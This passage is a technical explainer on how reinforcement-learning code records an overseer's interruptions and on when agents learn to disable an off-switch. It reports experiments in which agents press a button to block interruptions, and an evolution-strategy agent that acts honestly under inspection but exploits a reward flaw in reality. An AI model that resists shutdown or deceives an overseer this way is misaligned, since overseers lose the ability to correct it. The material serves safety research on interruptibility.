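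If the code stores the executed action, "back", Q-learning learns that going back from C is worth less than going forward. Going straight is still worth 9, compared with 8.1 for the detour, so the robot goes straight and does not press the button. If the code stores the proposed action, "forward", half the attempts to go forward from C seem to lead back to the start. The estimate for "forward" falls from 10 to 8.6, which lowers the value of going straight to 7.8, so the robot takes the detour over the button. Ordinary Sarsa also values going straight at 7.8, even when the code stores the executed action, because its target for the step into C includes the drive back.

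Whether a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the overseer or ignore it depends on which action is stored in the record. If the record contains the proposed action, the agent treats the override as part of the corridor's dynamics, much as it treats a stop labeled terminal as the end of the task.

### The off-switch gridworld

An early test with neural networks depended on this field. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments for safety problems, one of which resembles the corridor. The agent must walk through a narrow passage to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for every step. One cell in the passage interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, at 100 steps at most. A button off the direct path turns the interruptions off. The agent earns the most by pressing the button, but the researchers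 wanted an agent that doesn't press it.

They trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C learns a policy and a value function together from its own recent behaviour. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, uses Q-learning and learns from a replay buffer. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem would predict for Q-learning.

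Rainbow's result required two precautions. First, Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation so that when an interruption replaced the agent's action, say "left" with "up", the code updated the value of "up". Second, they made Rainbow bootstrap after every step, instead of first adding up the rewards of several steps as it normally does. Those extra steps include whatever actions the agent or the overseer took next, so they bring back some of Sarsa's behaviour.

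The test provides limited evidence because it uses one small grid and compares two algorithms that differ in many ways besides the next action in the target. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. They also acknowledge that their score for safe behaviour, which counts reward only in episodes without an interruption, would itself introduce a bias if it were used for training.

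Another test in the same paper shows what an agent loses by ignoring changes to its actions. On the way to a goal worth 50, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, after which it moves at random nine times out of ten. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the drunken state as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's Q-learning update with Sarsa's, it learned to avoid the flask.

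### Modified actions and four objectives

Leike and colleagues attributed these results to the difference between off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy from data produced by another, and on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy that produced the data. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, argue that this is the wrong distinction. They add to the MDP a rule P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π, and call the result a modified-action MDP. If P_A matches π, the result is an ordinary MDP. Otherwise, P_A can represent an overseer's overrides, a ban on certain actions, a damaged motor or the whisky. Because P_A may depend on the whole policy, it can also represent an overseer who inspects the agent's plans for other situations before letting it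 proceed.

In an ordinary MDP, several ways of stating the learning problem have the same solution. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer guaranteed when something modifies the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation searches for the policy with the highest total reward, regardless of how that reward came about. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and moving towards those that score well. The solution is the best policy for the modified task, so the agent has an incentive to get around the modifications in any way that increases its reward.

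Q-learning aims to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which contains the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum over next actions, but not P_A. The solution is therefore the optimal policy for the uninterrupted task, even though all the data come from the interrupted one. This extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning to any kind of modification, provided that training still visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

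The other two objectives come from Sarsa, which becomes ambiguous when the proposed and executed actions differ. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action in the target from the agent's policy, as Safe Sarsa does, and it also solves the uninterrupted task. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was executed. For any fixed policy, it learns the true value of taking an action now and being subject to modifications afterwards. But it compares actions in the current state as if the chosen one will be executed. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid states where overrides happen, but none to disguise its choice once it is in one.

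Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which an overseer replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. The action has the highest estimated value as long as the policy sometimes chooses something else. Once the policy always chooses it, the override makes it a bad choice, so no policy is ever best by its own estimates.

To separate the objectives, Langlois and Everitt designed a task with an overseer. The agent first chooses between a simulated and a real version of a job, and gets the other one 10% of the time. In either version, it can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest work is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters the real version, the overseer checks what its policy would do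 in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the overseer forces it to abort, with a penalty of 3.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job and tried to exploit in both simulation and reality, so the overseer repeatedly caught them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulated job, where nobody would intervene, and exploited it. The evolution strategy found the plan with the highest reward, which was to choose the real job, behave honestly in simulation and exploit in reality. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the agents with the worst scores may be preferable here because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

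They also repeated the two gridworld tests on slightly altered grids, using agents that store a separate value for each state and action. This is a cleaner comparison than A2C against Rainbow, because the two versions of Sarsa differ only in which next action the target uses.

| Algorithm | Policy it aims for | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best for the uninterrupted task | no | yes |
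| Virtual Sarsa | best for the uninterrupted task | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | allows for later modifications | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | best with modifications included | yes | no |

Towards the end of training, however, Virtual Sarsa's tendency to disable the switch rose again, and individual runs alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in this environment, which doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorem.

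### Why "on-policy or off-policy" doesn't settle it

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since the next action in its target comes from the agent's current policy, but it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, and they respond to overrides in two different ways. In another experiment, the agent chose among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, while an overseer tended to carry out whichever option the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa kept choosing the option with the highest reward and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to choose mostly the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly from the rewards that follow each action, split its choices between the first two options and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave an exact account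 of REINFORCE's behaviour to later work.

The rule also fails in the other direction. Q-learning is off-policy, but in the corridor it learned to press the button when the code stored the proposed action instead of the executed one. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about the whisky. Q-learning would avoid the flask if the code recorded the action from before the modification, because it would treat drunkenness as part of the environment. A designer can therefore build an agent that ignores the off-switch and avoids the whisky by storing executed actions for the overseer's overrides and proposed actions for the effects of drink. This works only for modifications that depend on what the policy does in the current state. If the overseer examines the policy's behaviour in other states, the overrides can't be treated as part of the environment.

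To predict whether an agent will learn to avoid an overseer, we need to know which action the code stores and which next action it uses to compute the target. When a stop ends the episode, labeling it as truncation or termination determines that next action.

### Pruning interrupted steps

Systems with several learning agents need a further remedy, because one agent can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close that braking might cause a crash. Bob's car arrives faster when Adam doesn't brake, so it learns to follow too closely, even though nobody ever interrupted it. As a result, Adam can no longer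 brake safely.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over well to this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other is doing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the reference to an optimal policy. Their "dynamic" version requires that the agents keep exploring everything and that each update, given the current values, state and action, doesn't depend on the probability of interruption. Q-learning meets the condition if every agent sees what all the others did, but not if each sees only its own action. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 when their choices match, and interruptions force the second agent to choose 1. The more often the second agent is interrupted, the less often the first is rewarded for choosing 0, and the first can't account for the change because it doesn't see the second's action.

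Their solution is to signal to all agents whenever any one of them has been interrupted and to delete that step from everyone's data. In their model, the overseer steps in before the action, based on the state alone, so the deleted steps don't have systematically better or worse outcomes than the others that began with the same state and actions. Deleting interrupted episodes does bias the data in the counterexample above, which El Mhamdi and colleagues also cite, because the overseer there reacts to where the action has led, and deletion removes the bad outcomes.

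For a single agent, correct pruning is equivalent to labelling the interruption as a truncation. If the overseer takes over at C, the interrupted step is the one out of C. The code discards that step and keeps the step into C, whose target still includes V(C). Deleting the step into C as well would bring the bias back. With several agents that could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, interruptions may still push them towards one pattern even when pruning is correct, because interruptions change how often each state occurs.

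### Continuing the episode in simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a more elaborate remedy, in which the agent keeps earning reward after an interruption. Pressing the button disconnects the agent from its robot and connects it to a simulated copy of the world, where it continues the task. Meanwhile, the operator can drive the real robot to safety. The simulation generates the agent's reward step by step, whereas bootstrapping adds the critic's estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn.

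Returning the agent to reality is the awkward part, because the real robot may now be far from its work. Riedl and Harrison use a frozen copy of the policy to drive the robot back while the learning agent stays in the simulation. They reconnect the agent to the robot only once the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

They tried this on a small grid with a Q-learning agent that earned 10 per step at its workplace and lost 1 per step elsewhere, in trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated human regularly pressed a button and moved the agent away. Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 per trial. With ordinary interruptions during training, it learned to go and disable the button first, and earned 9,945. With the simulation, it left the button alone and was credited with the full 9,967, although the real robot spent 263 steps away from its workplace or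 on its way back. When the researchers returned the agent to its robot immediately, it still left the button alone, but its total dropped to 9,758. After they moved the button one cell and removed the penalty for steps elsewhere, the agent disabled the button every time.

The agent that learned to disable the button under ordinary interruptions was a Q-learner, which seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem. The set-up could explain this in two ways. The theorem requires that the agent sometimes keeps working while the button is down, but this agent never did because every press took effect. The code may also have stored the agent's proposed action. If so, continuing to work would have appeared to lead somewhere else whenever the human reached the button. Riedl and Harrison don't report which action the code stored.

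They do not prove that their method works in general, and a grid is far easier to simulate convincingly than a warehouse. The simulation also has to be as hard as the real task. If the agent does worse in the simulation, it can still learn to avoid the button, and if it does better, it can learn to get itself interrupted.

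## Recording stops in actor-critic training

The corridor robot has so far kept a table of values and taken the action with the highest value. A2C and PPO, which appeared above in the off-switch test and the hopping experiments, learn a separate policy (the actor) alongside the critic and use the critic to judge the policy's actions. The label on a stop therefore affects both the critic's target, as before, and the number used to update the policy.

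### From a rollout to an advantage

Training alternates between collecting data and learning from it. The current policy runs for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the environment at once, and produces a record called a rollout. *rl-triton* gives 8 copies running 128 steps each as a standard size for PPO, while fast robot simulators run thousands of copies. Because the length is fixed, the record from one copy may contain several short episodes or end partway through a long one.

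The code then calculates an advantage for each step, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. A2C updates the policy once per rollout, while PPO goes over the same rollout several times and limits how far the probabilities can move. Both then discard the data and collect more.

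The simplest estimate of the advantage is the one-step error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This relies heavily on V(sₜ₊₁), which may be wrong. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, therefore adds the errors from later steps with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The programmer sets λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. With λ = 1, the critic's estimates for the states in between cancel out, leaving the sum of the discounted rewards that followed, minus V(sₜ). Raising λ makes the advantages noisier but less dependent on the critic. A2C usually uses λ = 1, and PPO usually uses about 0.95.

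The code works backwards through the rollout, since Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁. Where episodes end, it needs two separate masks:

δₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − terminatedₜ)V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ(1 − endedₜ)Aₜ₊₁

Here "ended" is 1 for a termination or a truncation. The mask in the first line removes the value of the successor state, so it should apply only when the task is over. The mask in the second line cuts the backward sum at every ending, because the next entry in the record belongs to another episode and its rewards are unrelated to this action. The two masks therefore need separate flags instead of a single "done" flag.

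A rollout can also run out while an episode is still going. The following pseudocode handles all three boundaries:

```
later = 0
for t from the last step back to the first:
    if terminated[t]:                 # the task is over
        next_value = 0
        later = 0
    else if truncated[t]:             # a stop or a time limit
        next_value = V(final_state[t])
        later = 0
    else if t is the last step:       # the rollout ran out
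        next_value = V(state_after_rollout)
    else:
        next_value = V(state[t+1])

    error = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - V(state[t])
    later = error + gamma * lambda * later
    advantage[t] = later
    critic_target[t] = later + V(state[t])
```

When a rollout ends mid-episode, PPO uses the value of the state the agent had reached and adds no later temporal-difference errors. A stop recorded as a truncation needs the same calculation, so it requires no new mathematics, but the code has to save the right state.

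The last line sets the critic's target to the advantage plus the critic's current estimate. *gae recursion*, a short technical note, recommends this so that the critic trains towards the same kind of quantity that the advantage calculation uses. At a stop, the target is r + γV(s') if the step is labelled truncated and r if it is labelled terminal, as in the one-step case.

### The advantage of walking into a stop

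Call the start of the corridor A. As before, γ = 0.9, the step from A to C earns nothing, and the step after C earns 10. Suppose the critic has learned the values of the uninterrupted task, V(A) = 9 and V(C) = 10, and the overseer stops the robot as it arrives at C. The one-step error is

- 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 with a truncated label
- 0 − 9 = −9 with a terminal label.

The stop cuts the backward sum, so these are also the advantages, whatever λ is. With the truncated label, the trip leaves the probability of going straight where it was. The terminal label makes going straight less likely, although the robot did exactly what the critic expected of it. (Many PPO programs subtract the batch average from all advantages first, so 0 then means "no change" only relative to the other actions in the batch.)

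The figure of −9 overstates the lasting effect, because the critic also adapts to the terminal label. Suppose the robot takes each route half the time and the overseer stops half of the straight trips. V(A) then settles at 6.3, midway between 4.5 for the straight route and 8.1 for the detour over the button. A straight trip now has an advantage of −6.3 if the overseer stops it and 2.7 if not, or −1.8 on average, while a detour has an advantage of 1.8, so the policy shifts towards the button. With truncated labels, V(A) settles at 8.55, the straight route has an advantage of 0.45 whether or not the overseer steps in, and the policy shifts away from the button.

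With λ above 0, the error at a stop also counts against the actions that came before it. The example code in *The Value of Autoresetting*, a tutorial on how parallel environments restart, uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. With these values, each step back multiplies the error by about 0.94, so more than half of it still reaches an action ten steps before the stop. GAE carries the penalty back that far in a single rollout, while one-step Q-learning would need many updates.

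### When the critic lags behind

With a truncated label, the advantage at a stop is only as good as the critic's estimate of the state the agent had reached. Suppose V(A) = 9 is right but V(C) has reached only 4 so far, and λ = 1. If the overseer stops the robot at C, its advantage for going straight is

0.9 × 4 − 9 = −5.4

If nobody stops it, the first error is also −5.4. But the next step earns 10 where the critic expected 4, an error of 6, and the total is

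−5.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 0

The robot took the same action in the same place both times. The later reward corrected the critic's mistake in the unstopped run, and the stopped run never got that far. A lower λ narrows the gap by giving the correction less weight:

| λ | Stopped at C | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| 0.5 | −5.4 | −2.7 |
| 0.95 | −5.4 | −0.27 |
| 1 | −5.4 | 0 |

An unstopped run's advantage exceeds a stopped run's by γλ times the amount by which the critic underestimates C. If the overseer stops a fraction p of arrivals, the stops lower the average advantage of going straight by pγλ times that amount. With λ = 1 and a new critic that values every state at 0, the reduction is pγ × 10, the full hidden penalty of the terminal label, so the two labels have the same effect at the start of training. If the critic overestimates C, stopped runs get the higher advantage. At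 V(C) = 14 and λ = 1, a stopped run gets an advantage of 3.6 and an unstopped run gets 0, so the policy shifts towards being stopped.

A lagging critic can also change which route the robot prefers. With λ = 1 and half of the arrivals stopped, the straight route returns 9 on an unstopped trip and 0.9 × V(C) on a stopped one. At V(C) = 4 the average is 6.3, below the detour's 8.1. The straight route's average exceeds the detour's only once V(C) passes 8. Until then the policy shifts towards the button, even though the code labels every stop correctly.

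This may correct itself. Once V(C) reaches 10, a robot that normally takes the detour has V(A) = 8.1, and any straight trip has an advantage of 0.9 whether or not the overseer steps in. But A2C and PPO learn only from what the current policy does, so a policy that almost never goes straight will seldom get this correction. Frequent stops also leave fewer runs from which the critic can learn C's value. The problem can also persist beyond early training, as in the racing-car experiments, where a fully trained critic still misjudged the value of states beside a wall.

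The best evidence that PPO works with an imperfect critic comes from the time-limit experiments of Pardo and colleagues, who changed PPO's GAE code as described here. But a time limit doesn't depend on the robot's action, so an error in the critic's last estimate affects the alternative actions about equally, whereas after an overseer's stop it counts only against the actions that led to the stop. Good results with time limits are therefore weak evidence of how much a lagging critic matters when an overseer stops the robot.

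Setting λ = 0 would remove the gap between stopped and unstopped runs, but every advantage would then depend entirely on the critic's estimate of the next state. A more targeted option is to cut the backward sum at C on every trip, stopped or not. Both runs then have an advantage of −5.4, so the critic's error no longer penalizes stopped runs more than unstopped ones. This option requires the programmer to know in advance where the overseer might step in. Its effect is derived from the arithmetic, not from a published test. Another option is to hold the policy fixed until the critic has corrected its estimates, as Pronovost and colleagues did.

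### Automatic resets and the final observation

Training code often loses the state in which the overseer stopped the robot, because libraries reset each copy of an environment as soon as its episode ends. When many copies run in parallel, their episodes end at different times, and making every copy wait for the slowest would waste most of the computer's time. *The Value of Autoresetting* compares the two common ways of doing these resets.

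With a same-step reset, the call that ends the episode also starts the next one. It returns the first observation of the new episode and stores the real final observation separately. If the code uses the returned observation as the successor state, it uses V(A) instead of V(C), and the advantage at the stop is 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. The robot gets a small penalty for being stopped, even though the label is correct. This mistake has no effect under a terminal label, which multiplies the successor value by zero. A programmer who corrects only the flag in code that treats every ending as terminal will therefore fix the labeling error but make the advantage depend on the wrong successor value.

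With a next-step reset, the call that ends the episode returns the real final observation, so the advantage at the stop is correct. The following call resets the environment and ignores the policy's action. This adds an extra step to the rollout, in which the robot seems to jump from C back to A with zero reward, and the code must exclude that step from training. Suppose the overseer stops half of the arrivals at C and the robot always goes straight. If the extra step is included, V(C) settles at about 8.4 instead of 10 with one-step targets, because half of the recorded steps out of C lead back to A.

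### How libraries pass a stop to the training code

In Gymnasium, a programmer can add stops with a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment. After each step, the wrapper checks whether the overseer has called a stop. If so, it returns "truncated" as true and leaves "terminated" as the environment set it. The wrapper must be inside the layer that performs resets, so that it passes on the observation from before the reset. For code from before version 0.26 of Gym, the wrapper must also add an entry named "TimeLimit.truncated" to the extra information about the step. Such code uses that entry to identify truncations, as the Farama Foundation's tutorial shows, and will treat a stop without it as a termination.

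The reset mode determines where the final observation is stored. Gymnasium's parallel environments have used next-step resets by default since version 1.0, according to *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025), an explanation by one of Gymnasium's maintainers. Version 1.1 added same-step resets as an option, with the final observation stored under "final_obs". Earlier versions stored it under "final_observation", so old code may look in the wrong place. Towers warns that training code must be written for one specific mode. ManiSkill, a library of simulated robot tasks, fixes the mode at same-step instead of following Gymnasium's default (*Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*).

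Same-step resets had a further problem in version 1.1, where several wrappers that change observations before the policy sees them, for example by rescaling them, didn't change the copy stored under "final_obs". The critic would then have to value a state in units it had never trained on. Gymnasium also lets the programmer turn off automatic resets and choose which environment copies to reset. This suits an overseer who works from the training loop, because the real final state is still available when the stop happens.

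Towers mentions that programmers who accept some error in the values can skip bootstrapping at truncations and ignore "final_obs". This may be a reasonable shortcut for a time limit of 1,000 steps, but for an overseer's stops it has the same effect as labelling them terminal.

Stable-Baselines3, a widely used collection of training algorithms, always resets an environment in the same step that ends an episode. The real final state is stored in "terminal_observation", according to the library's *Vectorized Environments* documentation. The library also sets "TimeLimit.truncated" to true whenever an environment reports a truncation without a termination, even if no time limit was involved. A stop from a custom wrapper therefore reaches the training code as a truncation if the wrapper sets only the truncation flag. If the wrapper sets both flags, the library treats the stop as a termination,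 which is correct when the robot completed its task on the same step but wrong when the programmer set both flags just to be safe.

A2C and PPO share the code in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*. At a truncation, this code adds γV(s') to that step's reward and then treats the step like any other ending. In the corridor, the robot earns nothing on the truncated step, but the code records a reward of 9, which gives the correct advantage of 0. These 9 points are literally a compensatory reward, stored in the rollout along with the real rewards.

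The code makes this addition only if it finds both the truncation entry and the final observation. A programmer who writes a new kind of parallel environment has to supply both, and if either is missing, the code treats the stop as terminal without an error message. Stable-Baselines3 also runs a user-supplied function, a callback, after every step. If an overseer tries to stop an episode by making the callback return false, the whole training run ends before the code stores the step, and the unfinished rollout goes unused.

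Libraries differ in how explicitly they distinguish truncation from termination. *Design Decisions*, from the smaller library gxm, describes a separate field for the agent's actual state at truncation, which roughly doubles the memory needed for observations. *rl-triton* reports that PufferLib, which is built for speed, offers a single "done" flag and no way to supply a continuation value. A programmer could still record a truncated stop in PufferLib by adding γV(s') to the reward by hand.

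*rl-triton* also points out that mistakes in these calculations often produce plausible numbers instead of a crash, so ordinary testing can miss them. The corridor can be used as a simple check. With V(A) fixed at 9, V(C) fixed at 10, and the robot stopped at C, the advantage of the step from A should be 0. A result of −9 means that the code treated the stop as terminal, and −0.9 means that it used the start of the next episode. The same check works for a rollout that ends at C. A positive result there suggests that the code counted V(C) twice, once in the one-step error and again as the starting value of the backward sum.

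## Recording stops in replay-based training

PPO and A2C discard each rollout soon after collecting it. DQN and soft actor-critic (SAC) keep transitions in a replay buffer, which may hold a million of them, so the code reads a stop's flag again each time it samples the transition recorded at that stop.

### One stopped transition

When the overseer stops the corridor robot at C, the buffer should receive the state A, the action "straight", the reward 0, the successor state C, and two flags: terminated = 0 and truncated = 1. DQN later computes the target

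r + γ × (1 − terminated) × max Q(s', a')

which is 0.9 × 10 = 9. With terminated = 1 it would be 0. The truncated flag doesn't appear in the formula, but the code needs it to know where the episode ended.

SAC uses the same mask, but it replaces the maximum with

V(s') = min(Q₁(s', a'), Q₂(s', a')) − α log π(a'|s')

Q₁ and Q₂ are two critics, and taking the lower estimate guards against overestimation. The last term is the bonus for varied actions, weighted by α. SAC samples a' from its current policy during training, and the robot never executes it, so a truncated stop gets the same substitution as in Safe Sarsa. A terminal flag removes the future bonus along with the future reward, which probably caused the collapse that Pronovost and colleagues saw in Lunar Lander.

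### How often the code reuses a wrong flag

With random sampling from a full buffer, the expected number of draws per transition is the batch size times the number of updates per new transition. The buffer's size doesn't affect this number, because a larger buffer keeps each transition longer but picks it less often. Pronovost and colleagues' Lunar Lander settings have batches of 256 and one update per step, so the code draws each transition about 256 times. It draws early transitions more often, because the buffer holds fewer transitions while it is filling. With training starting at step 10,000 and room for a million transitions, the code draws each transition from the first 10,000 steps nearly 1,200 times. An overseer may also stop the agent most often when it is new.

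Each transition is drawn far fewer times in fast simulators. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained walking robots with SAC in 8,192 parallel simulations. Their settings imply about 8 draws per transition, not many more than the 5 passes over each rollout in their PPO settings. But their replay buffer holds about 25 rounds of data, so a wrong flag stays in use far longer than with PPO.

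Replaying mislabelled stops many times doesn't change the value the critic settles on, because the code also replays the correctly labelled transitions. Replay causes a problem when the rate of stops changes, because the buffer still holds data from before the change. Suppose the overseer used to stop half of the robot's arrivals at C and now stops none. If the old stops are labelled as terminal, going straight is worth 9 × (1 − 0.5x), where x is the share of straight trips in the buffer from before the change. The detour over the button is worth 8.1, so going straight is worth more only when x falls below 0.2. With a buffer of a million transitions and straight trips at a steady rate, the robot would need 800,000 new steps to stop preferring the button. If the old stops are labelled as truncated, going straight is worth 9 throughout.

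Pardo and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the gridworld in which large buffers slowed learning. How often an agent runs out of time depends on how it behaves, so old timeouts recorded as terminal reflect a policy the agent no longer follows. The agent lost 1 point per step in that gridworld, so a terminal label inflated the estimated value of the cells where time ran out. A large buffer would have kept those misleading records long after the agent had learned to reach the goal in time.

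### Storing the flags and the successor state

Like PPO, replay-based code needs two separate flags. Sabatini and colleagues store two fields: d, which is 1 at any ending, and b, which is 1 at a timeout. They multiply the successor's value by b + 1 − d. An overseer's stop can use the timeout field, but only if the programmer sets both:

| Step | d | b | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
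| robot falls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| timeout or stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| stop entered only in b | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The mistake in the last row would give the robot a target of 18 for being stopped at C, twice the correct value. These fields also can't represent a stop on the same step as a real ending, because both fields would be 1 and the code would bootstrap even though the task was over. Storing Gymnasium's "terminated" and "truncated" flags separately avoids both problems.

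The buffer also needs the state from before the reset. Sabatini and colleagues had to modify their simulator's interface to get it, because the simulator returned only the first state of the next episode. In *Tonic* (Pardo, 2020), a library of training algorithms, the environment returns two sets of observations, one to complete the current transition and one for choosing the next action. The two sets differ only after a reset.

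Stable-Baselines3's shortcut for PPO, which adds γV(s') to the reward at a truncation, doesn't work with a replay buffer. Sabatini and colleagues explain that the critic changes while the transition is in storage, and that SAC needs an action from the current policy, whereas the stored value reflects the policy at the time of collection. In the corridor, suppose the critic valued C at 4 when the stops occurred. The shortcut would have stored a reward of 3.6 for each stop. After the critic learns that C is worth 10, the unstopped trips have a target of 9, but the stopped ones still have 3.6. If half of the trips were stopped, the average target is 6.3, and the robot prefers the button. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the state itself and recompute its value each time the transition is sampled.

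This also gives replay an advantage over PPO. If the critic undervalues C, the target for a stopped trip starts too low, but it rises on later draws as the critic learns from stored steps out of C, even if the robot doesn't go straight again.

### Multi-step targets

Many replay-based algorithms add up the rewards of several steps before they bootstrap, so that news of a distant reward travels faster. For a window of n steps, the target is

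r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

If a stop falls on step k of the window, the sum should end there, with γᵏV(sₖ) as its last term. If the task itself ends on step k, the sum ends there without that term. Sabatini and colleagues implement this rule for timeouts, with five-step windows.

Suppose the corridor has one more cell, B, where every episode now begins. The route is B, A, C and then the goal, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 on the last step. The correct values are 8.1 for B, 9 for A and 10 for C. The overseer stops the robot at C, and the code builds a three-step window from B. The third stored step belongs to the next episode, in which the robot again moves from B to A.

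| What the code does | Target for the step from B |
|---|---|
| ends the window at the stop and bootstraps from C | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| treats the stop as terminal | 0 |
| ends at C but discounts for all three steps | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 |
| carries on into the next episode | 0.729 × 9 = 6.56 |

An unstopped trip also has a target of 8.1, computed from the real reward of 10. The two targets match only because the critic's estimate for C is correct. As with GAE, an error in that estimate would give stopped and unstopped trips different targets.

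Longer windows also spread a labelling error to more targets. Wrongly labelling a stop as terminal corrupts one target in one-step learning, but with five-step windows it corrupts the targets of the last five steps before the stop. If each of those steps is drawn 8 times, the code would use the wrong flag about 40 times.

In replay-based training, "truncation" can also mean cutting a multi-step window short, even though the episode may have continued past the cut. *MINT* (2026) studies when to make this cut, using the stored and current probabilities of each action to judge whether old data still match the policy. The same rule still applies, so when the window reaches its maximum length, the target keeps the value of the last state observed.

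### Prioritised sampling

Some algorithms draw a transition more often when its target is far from the critic's current estimate, because such transitions are thought to be more informative. A stop mislabelled as terminal keeps a large error even after the estimate settles. In the original corridor, suppose the overseer stops 10% of arrivals at C and the code labels the stops terminal. Under uniform sampling, the estimate for going straight settles at 8.1, the same as for the detour. The error is then 8.1 for each stopped trip and 0.9 for each unstopped one. If the chance of a draw is proportional to the error, the code draws each stopped trip nine times as often as each unstopped one.

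The estimate therefore falls further. It settles where the pull from both kinds of trip is equal:

p × Q² = (1 − p) × (9 − Q)²

With p = 0.1 this gives Q = 6.75, well below the detour's value. The robot now starts to prefer the button at a stop rate of about 1.2% instead of 10%. Implementations usually make the priorities more even and shrink the updates for transitions that they draw too often. A full correction restores the uniform average of 8.1, but a partial one leaves some of the extra penalty. Truncated labels prevent the problem because stopped and unstopped trips have the same one-step target and so the same priority.

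An alternative is to sample recent transitions more often. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared several sampling rules on 29 simulated humanoid tasks and found that one favouring recent transitions improved on uniform sampling by 14.1% on average, measured by the area under the learning curve. The comparison didn't involve mislabelled stops, but favouring recent transitions would at least make old flags lose their influence on training sooner after a programmer fixed the code.

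### Evidence from time limits

Several experiments measure what happens when a replay-based algorithm treats timeouts as terminal, which is indirect evidence about an overseer's stops. The clearest comes from *Learning to Locomote*, which used TD3, an off-policy relative of SAC, and averaged 10 runs per setting. One of the bodies, HalfCheetah, has no falling condition, so every episode runs to the limit of 1,000 steps and only one transition in 1,000 has a wrong flag. If those errors were spread evenly, the compounding formula with γ = 0.99 would lower the values by only about 9%. Yet HalfCheetah was one of the two bodies that gained most from bootstrapping at the timeouts. (The paper reports the gains as learning curves, without figures.)

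The size of the individual errors may explain this. The HalfCheetah agent earned a reward of about 2.8 per step in the paper's standard setting, so a running robot's state is worth roughly 280. At a mislabelled timeout, the target drops from about 280 to about 3. With batches of 100, one batch in ten contains such an outlier, and the network can't predict which steps will produce one because its input doesn't include the elapsed time.

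Other results suggest the same benefit but don't isolate the label's effect. Pardo's published comparison in *Tonic* used PPO, but he reports that further experiments confirmed the benefit for the library's other algorithms, most of which use replay. Those algorithms did better than an older library's versions on four of five tasks, but they also scaled actions and observations differently. Sabatini and colleagues give timeouts recorded as failures as one of three reasons why SAC had lagged behind PPO on walking robots. Their version matched PPO on all the robots they tested, but they made several changes at once and didn't test the timeout fix separately.

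*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead gave the agent the remaining time as an input, so that the critic can predict a timeout, and reported a "great impact on performance" for SAC and PPO. The equivalent for stops would be to show the agent whether the overseer is about to act. That would be a bad idea if stops are labeled terminal, because the agent may be able to avoid the overseer, whereas it can't delay a timeout.

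### Repairing old data

In offline training, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, so new data never displaces a wrong flag. If the dataset has only one "done" flag for both termination and truncation, a programmer can relabel the oversight stops using a separate log of them, if one exists. Episode length identifies ordinary timeouts, since they all end at the step limit, but it doesn't distinguish a stop at step 412 from a failure at the same step.

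If the task's own ending depends only on the state, the programmer can work around a missing log by applying the ending rule to each final state. Any episode whose final state doesn't satisfy the rule must have ended for an outside reason. Pardo's library does something similar while it runs. For one set of simulated tasks, it checks whether the current physical state counts as an ending under the task's own rule. Such a check is enough to set the bootstrap mask correctly, but it doesn't distinguish an overseer's stop from a software crash.

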